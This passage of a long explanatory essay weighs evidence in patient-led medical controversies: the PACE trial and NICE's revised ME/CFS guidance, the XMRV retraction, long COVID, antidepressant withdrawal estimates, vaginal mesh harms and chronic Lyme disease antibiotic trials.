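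Their best argument against bias comes from the pacing group. Those patients had as much time with a therapist, and before treatment they had at least as much confidence in pacing as the CBT group had in CBT. If hope alone produced better ratings, pacing should have done well, but it did not. Critics answer that therapists then raised expectations during CBT and graded exercise, but not during pacing. This is plausible, but the trial cannot test it.

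Sharpe and colleagues also point to other trials with similar results, but repeating an unblinded trial repeats its bias, so the additional trials provide less support than they seem to. A German-language overview from 2023, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome*, describes a further analysis of PACE in which patients tended to respond if their fears about activity eased. That fits the theory behind the therapy, but it would also fit a treatment that changed how patients thought about their symptoms, and therefore how they rated them, without changing the disease.

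In surveys collected by Kindlon and colleagues, more than 2,000 of 4,000 respondents said graded exercise had made them worse. Such surveys, like patient forums, over-represent people who were harmed, so the true proportion is probably lower. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that therapists outside the trial may also have increased activity too fast. That could explain the gap between the trial and the surveys, but patients who have to use ordinary clinics would still face that risk.

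### NICE changes its advice

NICE kept its 2007 recommendations after PACE appeared and did not decide to revise them until 2017. In its 2021 guideline, NICE tells clinicians not to offer general fitness programmes, exercise as a cure, or any programme that uses fixed increases in activity or assumes that deconditioning keeps the illness going. Clinicians can still offer CBT to help people live with the illness, but not as a cure.

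NICE still allows patients who want to be more active to follow a personal exercise programme under a specialist physiotherapist. They first cut their activity below its usual level, hold it there, and then adjust it up or down. NICE asks clinicians to explain that such programmes have helped some people, made others worse and made no difference to the rest. It warns them not to simply tell patients to go to the gym or exercise more, which is close to what ChatGPT told Deborah Holcomb.

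Three clinicians resigned from the guideline committee over the change, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*. In 2023 Peter White, the lead PACE investigator, and dozens of other doctors and researchers published eight objections in the *Journal of Neurology, Neurosurgery & Psychiatry*. NICE's reviewers had rated the trial evidence low or very low, partly because many trials had not required participants to have post-exertional malaise. White's group replied that NICE had adopted a new definition of the illness and then marked down older trials for not using it. They also said NICE had misdescribed graded exercise, because therapists in the trials negotiated each increase with the patient.

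The PACE paper describes negotiated increases, so the second complaint has some merit. But if a treatment may provoke a particular symptom, doctors need trials in patients who have that symptom, so it was reasonable to mark down the other trials. White's group objected more convincingly that NICE now recommends energy management, a form of pacing, with little trial evidence. Pacing had failed in PACE. Critics say that version of pacing was invented for the trial, but Action for ME helped design it and endorsed the manuals. NICE's case for energy management therefore rests mainly on patients' experience and caution about harm.

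### The Cochrane review and guidance elsewhere

*Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome*, a systematic review from the international organisation Cochrane, concludes that exercise probably reduces fatigue by the end of treatment, but that it is uncertain whether the benefit lasts and whether exercise causes serious harm.

When Cochrane (2019) published the current text, its editor-in-chief said the review still relied on methods from 2002 and definitions of the illness from the 1990s. She promised a full update, with advice from patients. In December 2024 Cochrane dropped the plan. Its *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'* cites too little new research and a lack of resources. Cochrane then reissued the old review as a 2024 version. *Some small changes for the better* (Candish, 2025) quotes an editorial note that dates the last search for studies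 to 9 May 2014. A reader or AI assistant that went by the publication date would think the evidence was ten years newer than it is.

*Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that thousands of people signed a petition to withdraw the review, but Cochrane said that no request had met its criteria for retraction. Hilda Bastian, who helped found Cochrane and led the advisory group for the abandoned update, is one of the review's main critics. *Six Months Later* (Bastian, 2025) notes that the review still says guidelines recommend exercise as a treatment, although guidelines in the United States, Britain and Germany no longer do. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had dropped both therapies by July 2017, four years before NICE did.

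Newer evidence has not ended the argument. Zhao, Gou and Zhang (2026), in *The efficacy of exercise in patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome*, pooled 17 trials with 1,944 patients and found that exercise reduced fatigue. Pooling more trials makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the main reason to doubt it, which is that patients know whether they are exercising. In November 2026, Charles Thornton, a former pain physiotherapist who has been largely bedbound since catching COVID-19, replied to an article defending rehabilitation. Thornton (2026), in *Response to "Rehabilitation is Not the Enemy"*, agrees that rehabilitation can include pacing and practical support, and need not mean exercise.

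Health bodies in several countries now agree that doctors should not prescribe graded exercise as a standard treatment for ME/CFS. Researchers still disagree about whether carefully supervised exercise modestly reduces fatigue in some patients. Someone who asks about "the consensus on exercise" could mean either the treatment guidance or the research on fatigue.

### What DecodeME adds

In August 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh released the first results of DecodeME, a genetic study they ran together with patients. They compared DNA from 15,579 people with ME/CFS and 259,909 people from the general population. Eight regions of the genome differed between the groups. Some lie near genes involved in the response to infection, and one overlaps with a region linked to chronic pain. None of the eight matched known genetic signals for depression or anxiety.

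People inherit their DNA before they fall ill, and inactivity cannot change it. The findings therefore suggest that biological differences help determine who gets ME/CFS, which a theory based on deconditioning and fear alone does not easily explain. But each variant changes a person's risk only slightly, so the results do not provide a diagnostic test. Only four of the eight signals also appeared in separate British and Dutch data. Depression has genetic risk factors too, so a genetic contribution does not by itself show that an illness is "physical" rather than "psychological".

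DecodeME also cannot show whether exercise helps or harms. Sharpe and colleagues note that similar therapies reduce fatigue in multiple sclerosis, a disease that visibly damages the nervous system.

### XMRV, a virus that was not there

In October 2009 the journal *Science* published a paper that seemed to vindicate patients. Researchers at the Whittemore Peterson Institute in Nevada, founded by the parents of a woman with the illness, reported finding XMRV, a mouse-related retrovirus, in 68 of 101 patients and only 8 of 218 healthy people. HIV is also a retrovirus, and some HIV drugs blocked XMRV in the laboratory. Many patients celebrated. Some paid for commercial tests, and a few persuaded doctors to prescribe antiretroviral drugs, which have side effects and had not been shown to help with the illness.

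Within three months, a London team tested 186 patients and found no XMRV in any of them. Other laboratories also failed to find it. In 2011 virologists showed that the virus had probably arisen by accident in the 1990s, when researchers grew a human prostate tumour in mice, and that contamination could explain the positive results. *Science* retracted the paper that December. A later blinded study, conducted by a team that included some of the original researchers, found no sign of XMRV infection in 147 patients or 146 healthy people.

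The claim about XMRV came from researchers, and the journal's reviewers accepted it, as patients did. But some patients kept defending it after independent laboratories failed to replicate it. Many in the same community who mistakenly trusted the XMRV claim were right to doubt PACE's recovery figures, because they knew about exertion from living with ME/CFS, which had not given them the same knowledge of viruses.

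### Long COVID

In the spring of 2020, health agencies said that people with mild COVID-19 usually recovered in about two weeks. Thousands of people who had not recovered found one another online. In May the archaeologist Elisa Perego used the hashtag #LongCovid to describe her own illness, and the name spread from patients to doctors. That month a group of patients, now called the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, published a survey of 640 people with lasting symptoms. Almost half had never had a COVID-19 test, often because they could not get one. A second survey later in 2020 included 3,762 people from 56 countries. Their most common symptoms after six months were fatigue, post-exertional malaise and trouble thinking.

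Later studies confirmed the central claim, that symptoms can last for months even after a mild infection. In *The Lancet* in 2022, Ballering and colleagues compared Dutch people who had caught COVID-19 with similar people who had not. Three to five months later, a core symptom had clearly worsened in 21.4% of the infected group and 8.7% of the others. The infection therefore probably caused the symptoms of about one infected person in eight.

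Researchers have also confirmed that post-exertional malaise occurs in long COVID. In 2024, Appelman and colleagues took muscle samples from 25 patients before and after hard exercise. The patients' muscles showed more damage and poorer energy production than those of healthy volunteers. The study was small, but it found physical changes consistent with what patients had described. In an American study published in 2025, 4.5% of people who had caught COVID-19 met the criteria for ME/CFS, compared with 0.6% of those who had not.

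The patients' surveys could not show how common long COVID was because they drew mainly on people who were still ill. They also listed more than 200 symptoms without a comparison group, and the Dutch results show that some people would have developed such symptoms anyway. Many patients suspected early on that lingering virus causes the illness, and researchers still do not know whether it does.

No treatment has yet proved to be a cure, and patient groups have tested some of the treatments they hoped would work. Many people with ME/CFS and long COVID take low-dose naltrexone, a small daily dose of a drug doctors normally use for addiction. In October 2026 the ME Association, a British patient charity, announced the results of its study of the drug in people with fatigue after COVID-19. Reid (2026), in *MEA Research*, reported that the drug had worked no better than a placebo.

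## Antidepressant withdrawal and vaginal mesh: patients who reported harm from treatment

Patients have blamed other standard treatments besides graded exercise for making them ill. People coming off antidepressants described symptoms that doctors often took for a return of depression. Women with vaginal mesh, a plastic net that surgeons implant to support the bladder or other pelvic organs, described severe pain that doctors often attributed to other causes. Both groups were right that the harm was real, but its frequency has been much harder to establish.

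### What doctors said about stopping antidepressants

NICE's 2009 depression guideline said withdrawal symptoms were "usually mild and self-limiting over about one week", but could be severe, particularly if the patient stopped abruptly. In 2018 Wendy Burn, then president of the Royal College of Psychiatrists, co-signed a letter to *The Times* that said unpleasant symptoms cleared up within two weeks in the vast majority of patients. In *Medical community must ensure that those needing support to come off antidepressants* (2020), Burn admits that the letter left out NICE's warning about severe symptoms.

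Patients were describing something different to one another. The website Surviving Antidepressants, founded in 2011, holds a huge collection of case histories from people who struggled to stop taking the drugs. Its founder, who goes by Altostrata, described acute withdrawal followed by continuing symptoms. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole With the Uncertainties of Antidepressant Withdrawal*, a 2025 essay in Psychiatry at the Margins, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab notes that patients went to online communities for ways to taper, sometimes cutting pills into smaller and smaller fractions over months or years. He knew of no high-quality randomised trial that could have shown their doctors how to taper the drugs safely.

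Anxiety and low mood can be symptoms of either withdrawal or depression, so a doctor could easily mistake one for the other. If the patient recovers after restarting the drug, that seems to confirm a relapse, but restarting the drug would also relieve withdrawal. A rapid recovery suggests withdrawal, because antidepressants usually take weeks to relieve depression. Aftab has seen patients become suicidal after abruptly stopping an antidepressant and recover rapidly after restarting it.

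Burn's own patients had not reported trouble stopping antidepressants, and she thought this might be because she had always reduced their doses slowly. After the letter caused an outcry, she spent a year meeting patient groups and concluded that she had underestimated the problem. In May 2019 the College called on NICE to change its guidance. Hawkes (2019), in *Royal College of Psychiatrists adds voice to concerns over NICE guidance*, called the College "a late recruit" to the patients' campaign. NICE amended the guideline that autumn to say that symptoms varied substantially and could last for months or more, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE amends depression guideline highlighting ‘severe’ and long-lasting withdrawal symptoms* (2019).

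The College's press release, RCPsych (2019), cited the experiences of patients and doctors and called for research to find out how common severe withdrawal was. Those experiences were enough to correct the guidance without that figure, since even a modest number of well-described cases can show that "about one week" is wrong for some people. An AI assistant that quoted the old guideline to someone three months into withdrawal could have persuaded them that their depression had returned.

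### Why the estimates differ

*A systematic review into the incidence, severity and duration of antidepressant withdrawal* (Davies and Read, 2019) combined 14 studies and found that 56% of people had withdrawal symptoms. In four large studies, 46% of those affected chose the most extreme severity rating offered. But some of the data came from online surveys, which are likely to over-represent people with symptoms (National Elf Service, *Antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*).

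*Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 79 studies of 21,002 patients, some of whom had stopped a placebo. *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* (Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues, 2025) pooled only the five of those studies in which researchers had asked about withdrawal symptoms systematically.

| Estimate | After an antidepressant | After a placebo | Difference |
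|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Read, any symptom | 56% | No comparison | Unknown |
| Henssler and colleagues, any symptom, all studies | 31% | 17% | 14 points |
| Henssler and colleagues, any symptom, within randomised trials | Varies by trial | Varies by trial | 8 points |
| Henssler and colleagues, severe symptoms | 2.8% | 0.6% | 2.2 points |
| Moncrieff and colleagues, any symptom, five studies | 55% | 30%, taken from Henssler's review | 25 points |

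Much of the gap between 56% and Henssler's headline figure of about 15% comes from subtracting the placebo rate. People get headaches and sleep badly for many reasons, and may notice these symptoms more if they expect withdrawal. The subtraction removes these cases. But Henssler's 31% rate and 17% placebo rate come from different sets of studies, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect how those studies were run. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) accept in *Double counting, double standards* that the subtraction is debatable, and point to the smaller difference within randomised trials.

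Subtracting the placebo rate can also underestimate withdrawal, because some people who would have had a headache anyway have withdrawal as well. If the two occur independently, rates of 31% after the drug and 17% after the placebo imply that withdrawal affects about 17% of people, rather than the 14% that subtraction gives. Moncrieff's figures imply 36% rather than 25%. Counting people with "any symptom" also gives a mild headache the same weight as disabling dizziness. In Henssler's data, any symptom was about twice as common after the drug as after the placebo, but severe symptoms were nearly five times as common.

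Estimates of withdrawal symptoms also depend on how researchers ask about them. Of Henssler's 62 study groups, 52 relied on general side-effect reports, open questions, clinicians' judgement or an unspecified method. Patients may not mention a symptom unless someone asks. Moncrieff and colleagues cite a trial of chiropractic treatment that found 88 times as many adverse events by asking patients as by waiting for them to report problems. But a checklist also picks up more symptoms unrelated to withdrawal. Baethge and colleagues cite a trial in which 44% of people who had stopped a placebo reported symptoms on a checklist. They also object that Moncrieff's five studies included only 601 people, most of whom had taken drugs with unusually high rates of withdrawal symptoms.

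### Short trials and long prescriptions

Half of antidepressant users in Britain have taken the drugs for more than a year, and almost half of those in the United States for more than five years. In Henssler's studies, patients had taken them for an average of 23 weeks, and researchers most often followed them for only two weeks after they stopped.

The same objection applies to a July 2025 *JAMA Psychiatry* review by Kalfas and colleagues, which covered 50 studies and 17,828 people. Its main analysis covered 11 trials that used a 43-item symptom checklist. After a week, people who stopped an antidepressant had on average one more symptom than people who stopped a placebo or kept taking the drug. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis on antidepressant withdrawal symptoms*, the psychiatrist Christiaan Vinkers said the review tempered "some of the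 more alarming claims". But an average of one extra symptom could mean that every patient had one, or that a tenth of patients had ten each. The checklist also doesn't measure severity, and it omits the electric-shock sensations that patients call brain zaps.

Horowitz, Hengartner and colleagues (2025) add in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful* that patients in ten of the 11 trials had taken the drug for three months or less. The other trial tested agomelatine, which is known to cause little or no withdrawal.

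The short length of the trials matters more if longer use increases the risk of withdrawal. Three meta-analyses, including those by Henssler and Kalfas, found no statistically significant link between length of use and withdrawal. Horowitz and colleagues compare looking for this link in short trials to looking for a link between age and dementia among people in their twenties. However, in the ten studies Henssler's team found with treatment lasting around a year or more, the withdrawal rate was 35%, close to the overall 31%. But in an older trial that briefly interrupted treatment after an average of 11 months, 66% of people on paroxetine and 60% on sertraline had withdrawal within a week, compared with 14% on fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly.

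Horowitz, Buckman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidepressants withdrawal effects and duration of use*, surveyed 310 patients of England's public talking-therapy services who had tried to stop taking antidepressants. Withdrawal symptoms affected 79% of them and lasted more than three months in 20%. The odds of a withdrawal syndrome were about ten times higher after two years' use than after less than six months. Only 18% of eligible patients replied, which could easily have inflated the 79%. The low response rate is less likely to explain the tenfold difference, but part of that difference may arise because people who find a drug hard to stop stay on it longer.

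Better controls have not settled the matter yet. *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* reports four or more symptoms in 50% of patients who stopped and 21% of a control group. The difference gives an estimated withdrawal rate of 29%, but the estimate is so imprecise that anything from 8% to 72% is plausible. Severe withdrawal probably affects a small minority of people after short treatment. Nobody has a reliable figure for people who have taken antidepressants for many years, so an assistant that told one of them "about 15%" would overstate what the trials can show.

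Researchers also disagree about how to tell withdrawal from relapse. Kalfas and colleagues concluded that depression appearing later after stopping antidepressants indicates a relapse, but according to *Psychiatry at the Margins*, their study was not designed to support that inference. A newer study, described by Dolan (2026) in *Emotional distress when stopping antidepressants appears to be due to withdrawal*, suggests that a surge of distress during tapering is generally withdrawal, and that physical symptoms such as dizziness help doctors recognise it.

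In October 2026 Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced that leaflets for certain antidepressants would name another lasting harm, post-SSRI sexual dysfunction, in which sexual problems continue after treatment ends. MHRA (2026) says the review followed concerns raised by patients and families. It also warns people not to stop these medicines without first speaking to a health professional.

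### Vaginal mesh

Most vaginal mesh is made of polypropylene, a plastic. Surgeons place a narrow strip of mesh under the urethra, the tube that drains the bladder, to treat stress incontinence, in which urine leaks when a woman coughs or exercises. They have also used larger sheets to treat prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel drops into the vagina. The incontinence operation is quick and helps most women, and it largely replaced more invasive surgery.

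Tissue grows through the mesh and anchors it, which also makes it very hard to remove. In some women the mesh wears through the vaginal wall or into the bladder. Others develop chronic pain that can make walking or sex impossible.

US manufacturers could sell a new mesh without a clinical trial if they showed it was similar enough to a product already on the market. In *BMJ Open* in 2017, Heneghan and colleagues reported that the clearance of 61 prolapse devices ultimately rested on claimed similarity to two earlier products, the Mersilene mesh of 1985 and the ProteGen sling of 1996. They found no new trial data at the time of clearance, and the first randomised trials appeared a median of five years later. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, an incontinence sling, in 1999, but devices cleared for their similarity to it stayed on sale.

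Complications from vaginal mesh could easily go unrecorded. A woman with hip or pelvic pain might see her family doctor, who had no reason to suspect an operation from years before. If she went to a hospital, it might not be the one that had operated on her, so her original surgeon would go on believing that the operation had gone well. British doctors could choose whether to report problems to the regulator, and no national register recorded which women had received which device.

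### Campaigns and bans

Women with complications from mesh found one another through the press and social media. Elaine Holmes and Olive McIlroy took a petition to the Scottish Parliament in 2014. Kath Sansom, a journalist, founded the campaign Sling the Mesh in England in 2015, and thousands of women joined. Regulators had already received warnings but acted slowly.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | The FDA alerts doctors to more than 1,000 reports of complications but calls them rare |
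| July 2011 | The FDA says serious complications of prolapse mesh are "not rare" |
| June 2014 | Scotland's health secretary asks hospitals to suspend mesh operations |
| January 2016 | The FDA moves prolapse mesh to its highest risk class, so manufacturers must prove it safe and effective |
| December 2017 | NICE says surgeons should use vaginal mesh for prolapse only in research |
| July 2018 | England pauses vaginal mesh operations for both prolapse and incontinence |
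| April 2019 | The FDA orders the last two US manufacturers of vaginal prolapse mesh to stop selling it |

Campaigners who wanted to ban all mesh had a stronger case against prolapse mesh than against incontinence slings, because women gained little from prolapse mesh in exchange for the risk. In PROSPECT, a British trial published in *The Lancet* in 2017, mesh relieved prolapse symptoms no better than ordinary repair over two years, and 12% of the women who received it had a mesh complication. Slings have clearer benefits and stayed on sale in the United States.

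### The Cumberlege review

In 2018 the British government asked Julia Cumberlege, a former health minister, to examine how the health system had responded to complaints about mesh and two drugs, the epilepsy medicine sodium valproate and the hormone pregnancy test Primodos. Her team heard from more than 700 people affected, and her review recommended England's 2018 pause on mesh operations.

The final report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), called the system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". Many women said that surgeons had not told them about the risks, or even that they would receive mesh. When they complained of pain, doctors told them it was normal or imaginary. The review could not determine how many women mesh had harmed because nobody had kept the necessary records. It recommended a database of every implanted device, specialist centres for removing mesh, and an independent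 patient safety commissioner. The government apologised and appointed the first commissioner in 2022.

### Finding a harm and counting it

Gurol-Urganci and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2018) later used hospital records to follow 95,057 women in England who had received a mesh sling for incontinence. Surgeons had removed some or all of the mesh from 1.4% within a year, 2.7% within five years and 3.3% within nine. Larger trials make rare harms easier to find, but a study of any size that stopped after one year would have missed more than half of these removals.

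Removal is also a narrow measure of harm. Keltie and colleagues counted a wider range of complications in similar records and reported a rate of 9.8% within five years. That figure still excludes women who never went back to hospital and those whose doctors did not connect their pain with the mesh.

Voluntary reports to regulators cannot establish how common a harm is. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If people report 6% of harms, 1,000 cases produce 60 reports. If a newspaper campaign then raises the share to 12%, the same number of cases produces 120 reports. The size of a campaign's membership is uncertain evidence for the same reason, because it depends on publicity as well as on how many people the treatment has harmed.

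A few detailed accounts can reveal a harm that large studies have missed, though they cannot show how common it is. A surgeon who finds mesh protruding through a patient's vaginal wall can identify the cause without a control group. Dizziness and low mood after stopping an antidepressant have many possible causes, so individual accounts of them prove less. But symptoms that return each time a patient tries to stop, and clear quickly when the patient restarts the drug, are strong evidence of withdrawal.

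## Chronic Lyme disease: real symptoms and long courses of antibiotics

Patients diagnosed with chronic Lyme disease mostly complain that doctors withhold antibiotic courses lasting months or years, whereas women with mesh and people coming off antidepressants complained about treatments that doctors had given them. Trials have found no lasting benefit from these long antibiotic courses, and some patients have died from them.

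Lyme disease is an infection with *Borrelia* bacteria, spread by tick bites. It often begins with a spreading rash, fever, headache and fatigue. Without treatment, the bacteria can reach the joints, heart and nervous system. The usual treatment is two to four weeks of antibiotics (Marzec, Nelson and colleagues, 2017, *Serious Bacterial Infections Acquired During Treatment of Patients*). About 476,000 Americans are diagnosed and treated each year.

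Patients and the doctors who side with them make four claims: that the suffering is real, that standard tests miss cases, that the infection survives standard treatment, and that months of antibiotics help. The evidence is strong for the first claim and gets weaker with each one that follows.

### Symptoms that outlast treatment

Some people still have fatigue, pain and trouble thinking long after they finish antibiotics for Lyme disease. The usual estimate is 10–20% of patients, but these symptoms are also common in people who never had the disease. The US National Academies' *Charting a Path Toward New Treatments for Lyme Infection-Associated Chronic Illnesses* (2025) describes a Dutch study that followed 1,135 treated patients. Symptoms lasted at least six months in 27.2% of them, compared with 21.2% of healthy people and 23.3% of people who had a tick bite but didn't develop Lyme disease.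 On these figures, the infection explains lasting symptoms in about 4–6% of treated patients.

A smaller American study counted only people whose symptoms also limited their daily lives. After a year, 13.7% of 234 patients met that definition, compared with two of 49 people (4.1%) who had never had Lyme disease. Estimates of how many people are affected therefore depend on the definition. But the suffering is real, whatever the cause, and the National Academies concluded that some treated patients develop persistent and often debilitating symptoms.

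Researchers call the best-documented form post-treatment Lyme disease syndrome (PTLDS). The term applies to patients who had confirmed Lyme disease and received the recommended treatment, but then had otherwise unexplained symptoms that began within six months of the diagnosis and lasted at least six months.

"Chronic Lyme disease" is a much looser label. Some practitioners apply it to people with no rash, no positive standard test and no known exposure to ticks. Prat, Dalbin and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis and treatment of “chronic Lyme”*, reviewed studies that re-examined people who had attributed their symptoms to Lyme disease. In the largest, 84% of 1,261 American patients had neither current Lyme disease nor PTLDS. In a French study of 301 patients, 81% had a different condition, such as depression, arthritis, sleep apnoea or Parkinson's disease.

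The new diagnoses also call for some caution. Three French centres assessed 1,000 patients between them, and the share left without any diagnosis was 6% at one centre and 29% at another. Prat and colleagues note that doctors could class a condition such as fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, as psychiatric, rheumatological or unexplained. A psychiatric label can also be wrong, as people with ME/CFS have experienced. The studies are good evidence that most of these patients did not have Lyme disease, but weaker evidence for the new diagnoses.

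### What the tests miss

Standard tests detect antibodies, which the immune system makes in response to the bacteria. Patients are right that a test in the first weeks can miss an infection, because antibodies take time to appear. Doctors can treat a typical rash without waiting for a positive result.

The claim is much weaker for people who have been ill for years. Marzec and colleagues point out that the recommended two-step test becomes more sensitive the longer a person has been infected. Someone infected for three years should have plenty of antibodies, so a negative result is good evidence against Lyme disease.

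False positives are the more common problem in this group. In *The wrong cure*, an opinion article published by CIDRAP, the physician Jake Scott explains two ways they arise. The body makes IgM antibodies early in an infection and IgG antibodies that last for years. If a patient who has been ill for years tests positive only for IgM, the result is almost certainly false, and under US guidance doctors should ignore IgM results after 30 days of illness. The other error involves the Western blot, which shows antibodies to different proteins as bands on a strip. A positive result requires five of ten IgG bands, because other bacteria have similar proteins. In one study, nearly half of healthy people had the most common band. A patient who sees "two bands present" on a laboratory report may mistake this for partial proof of infection.

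Even standard tests lead to misdiagnosis when doctors misread them. Prat and colleagues cite a review of 212 positive IgM blots at US Air Force clinics, of which 113 were false positives. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 91 of the people with false positives.

The more people without Lyme disease a doctor tests, the larger the share of positive results that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tired people have Lyme disease, and a test detects nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 59 people will test positive, and only nine of them, or 15%, will have the disease.

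Patients have one valid complaint about late testing. Antibodies can remain for years after the bacteria are gone, so standard antibody tests cannot confirm that treatment has cleared the infection.

### Whether the infection persists

Doctors who believe the infection persists suggest that the bacteria hide inside cells, shelter in protective films or suppress the immune system, as *Disulfiram (Tetraethylthiuram Disulfide) in the Treatment of Lyme Disease and Babesiosis* argues. The idea has some basis, since the National Academies mention reports of the bacteria in tissue from people who had died and in monkeys that researchers had treated late.

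Finding bacteria in a few bodies does not show that they cause fatigue in living patients. Researchers have proposed other causes, including an immune system that attacks the body, fragments of dead bacteria that keep provoking inflammation, and changes in how the brain processes pain. The National Academies took the failure of the antibiotic trials to suggest that surviving bacteria are not a primary cause of the illness, though they may matter in some patients. Persistent infection is therefore unproven and probably does not explain most cases.

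Counting the papers on each side of this question could give a misleading impression. Susnjak, Brehme and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms*, used three language models to sort 1,371 abstracts by the position they supported and the type of study. Case reports, animal experiments and test-tube studies tended to support persistent infection. Observational studies of patients, and the small number of trials and guidelines, tended to support the opposing view. The sorting is approximate, since two human experts had agreed on only 91 of 150 abstracts in an earlier exercise. But the pattern helps to explain how both sides can cite a long list of publications. A test-tube study can show that a drug kills bacteria that survive doxycycline, a standard antibiotic for Lyme disease, but it takes a trial to show that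 the drug makes patients better.

### The trials of longer treatment

The largest American trials were a pair that Klempner and colleagues reported in *Two controlled trials of antibiotic treatment in patients with persistent symptoms* (2001). All 129 patients had symptoms that persisted after treatment for well-documented Lyme disease. One trial enrolled 78 patients who still had antibodies to the Lyme bacterium, and the other enrolled 51 who did not. Half the patients received the antibiotic ceftriaxone intravenously for 30 days, then doxycycline tablets for 60 days. The others received matching placebos. The investigators had planned to recruit 260 people, but the trials' monitors recommended stopping after results from the first 107 showed that a difference between the groups was very unlikely to emerge.

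Three smaller American trials followed, led by Krupp, Cameron and Fallon. The table uses figures from the National Academies.

| Trial | Patients | Antibiotic | Result on antibiotic | Result on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klempner, 2001, with antibodies | 78 | 30 days by drip, then 60 days of tablets | 37% had better quality of life | 40% |
| Klempner, 2001, without antibodies | 51 | Same | 45% had better quality of life | 30% |
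| Krupp, 2003 | 55 | 28 days by drip | 64% had less fatigue | 19% |
| Cameron, 2008 | 86 | 3 months by mouth | 46% had better quality of life | 18% |
| Fallon, 2008 | 37 | 10 weeks by drip | Large gain in thinking and memory | Moderate gain |

The National Academies judged that the trials taken together showed no sustained benefit, though several rows seem to favour antibiotics and patients who cite them are citing real results. The difference in the second row comes from ten people improving on antibiotics and seven on placebo, which could easily be chance. Only 48 of Cameron's 86 patients completed the trial, so the result depends heavily on what happened to the rest. Fallon's trial was tiny, and a German neurology guideline, *Guidelines for diagnosis and treatment in neurology*, reports that none of the trials it examined found a sustained improvement in mental performance. Krupp's result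 for fatigue is the best evidence on the patients' side, but the same patients did not improve in mental speed, and one result in 55 people is weak justification for the risks of a drip.

*Randomized Trial of Longer-Term Therapy for Symptoms Attributed to Lyme Disease* (Berende et al., 2016) reports the largest trial, PLEASE, which was run in the Netherlands. Every patient received ceftriaxone by drip for two weeks, then 12 weeks of doxycycline, clarithromycin with hydroxychloroquine, or placebo, assigned at random. Among the 280 people analysed, average scores for physical quality of life at the end of treatment, on a scale from 15 to 61, were 35.0 on doxycycline, 35.6 on the two-drug combination and 34.8 on placebo. The confidence intervals ruled out an average benefit of more than about three points for either treatment.

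All three groups improved. Critics fairly point out that, because every patient had received ceftriaxone, the trial cannot show whether the drug, the patients' hopes or the passage of time was responsible. PLEASE compared 14 weeks of antibiotics with two weeks rather than with none, but that comparison does test the community's claim that *months* of antibiotics help.

*Generalizability in two clinical trials of Lyme disease* makes a better objection to Klempner's trials. The patients had been ill for an average of 4.7 years and had already taken about three courses of antibiotics, so the results may be weak evidence about people who are treated again sooner. They are also no evidence against treating someone newly diagnosed with Lyme disease or reinfected by another bite.

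Patients' own reports look more favourable. In MyLymeData, a patient registry, 52% of respondents were taking antibiotics for their symptoms, and 38% of those rated them moderately or very effective. These ratings are poor evidence that the drugs work, because a similar share of Klempner's antibody-positive patients (40%) improved on placebo, though the two figures measure different things.

An early study without a comparison group had even better results. *Post-Treatment Lyme Disease Syndrome* reports that 80–90% of its patients were cured or much better after three to six months of tetracycline. The doctors kept prescribing the drug until patients improved, for up to 11 months, so anyone who recovered on their own in that time would have counted as a success for the antibiotic.

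The claim that months of antibiotics help is therefore probably wrong for most people who have already had standard treatment.

### Deaths and infections from the treatment

Doctors often give long courses of intravenous antibiotics through a catheter that stays in a large vein for weeks or months, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. Most of the cases that Marzec and colleagues describe involved such catheters. In one, a woman in her late thirties with fatigue and joint pain started intravenous treatment after antibiotic tablets had not helped. Three weeks later she developed a fever and a rash, and she died of septic shock from a catheter infection.

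Another patient, a teenage girl, went into septic shock and survived after several weeks in hospital. A third patient had an infection that destroyed parts of two vertebrae. A woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, took seven months of intensive treatment for Lyme disease and developed a *Clostridium difficile* bowel infection that lasted more than two years. She later died of the nerve disease.

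Prat and colleagues found further cases, including a 30-year-old woman who died of an infection after 27 months with a catheter. They also describe harm from the diagnosis itself. A 30-year-old man with fatigue and abdominal pain received several courses of antibiotics. Doctors then discovered that he had advanced Hodgkin's lymphoma, an often curable cancer, and he died two years later.

Nobody knows how many people receive these treatments, but two studies give some idea of the risk. In Krupp's trial, three of the 27 people on placebo went to hospital with catheter infections, so the catheter was dangerous even without the antibiotic. In a study of 3,127 American patients, 7.3% of those on intravenous antibiotics were admitted to hospital, compared with 2.2% of those on tablets and 0.9% of those on neither. Sicker patients may have been more likely to get intravenous treatment, which could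 account for part of the gap.

Long courses of antibiotics probably have almost no benefit for chronic Lyme disease, so even a small chance of a fatal infection is a strong reason to refuse them. A patient might reasonably accept such risks for a treatment that worked.

### The Connecticut investigation

In 2006 the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) published Lyme disease guidelines that did not recognise a chronic form of the infection. Patient groups took their objections to Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, who subpoenaed the society's records on the grounds that the guidelines restricted competition. In *State official subpoenas infectious disease group*, Warner called the move unprecedented.

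Blumenthal announced his findings in May 2008. MDedge's *Update on "The Lyme Wars"* quotes him as saying his office had found "undisclosed financial interests held by several of the most powerful IDSA panelists". He also said the panel had ignored or minimised dissenting evidence. The society agreed to convene a new panel, with an ombudsman to vet its members for conflicts of interest. The guidelines stayed in effect in the meantime, according to *Lyme treatment accord ends antitrust probe* (2008).

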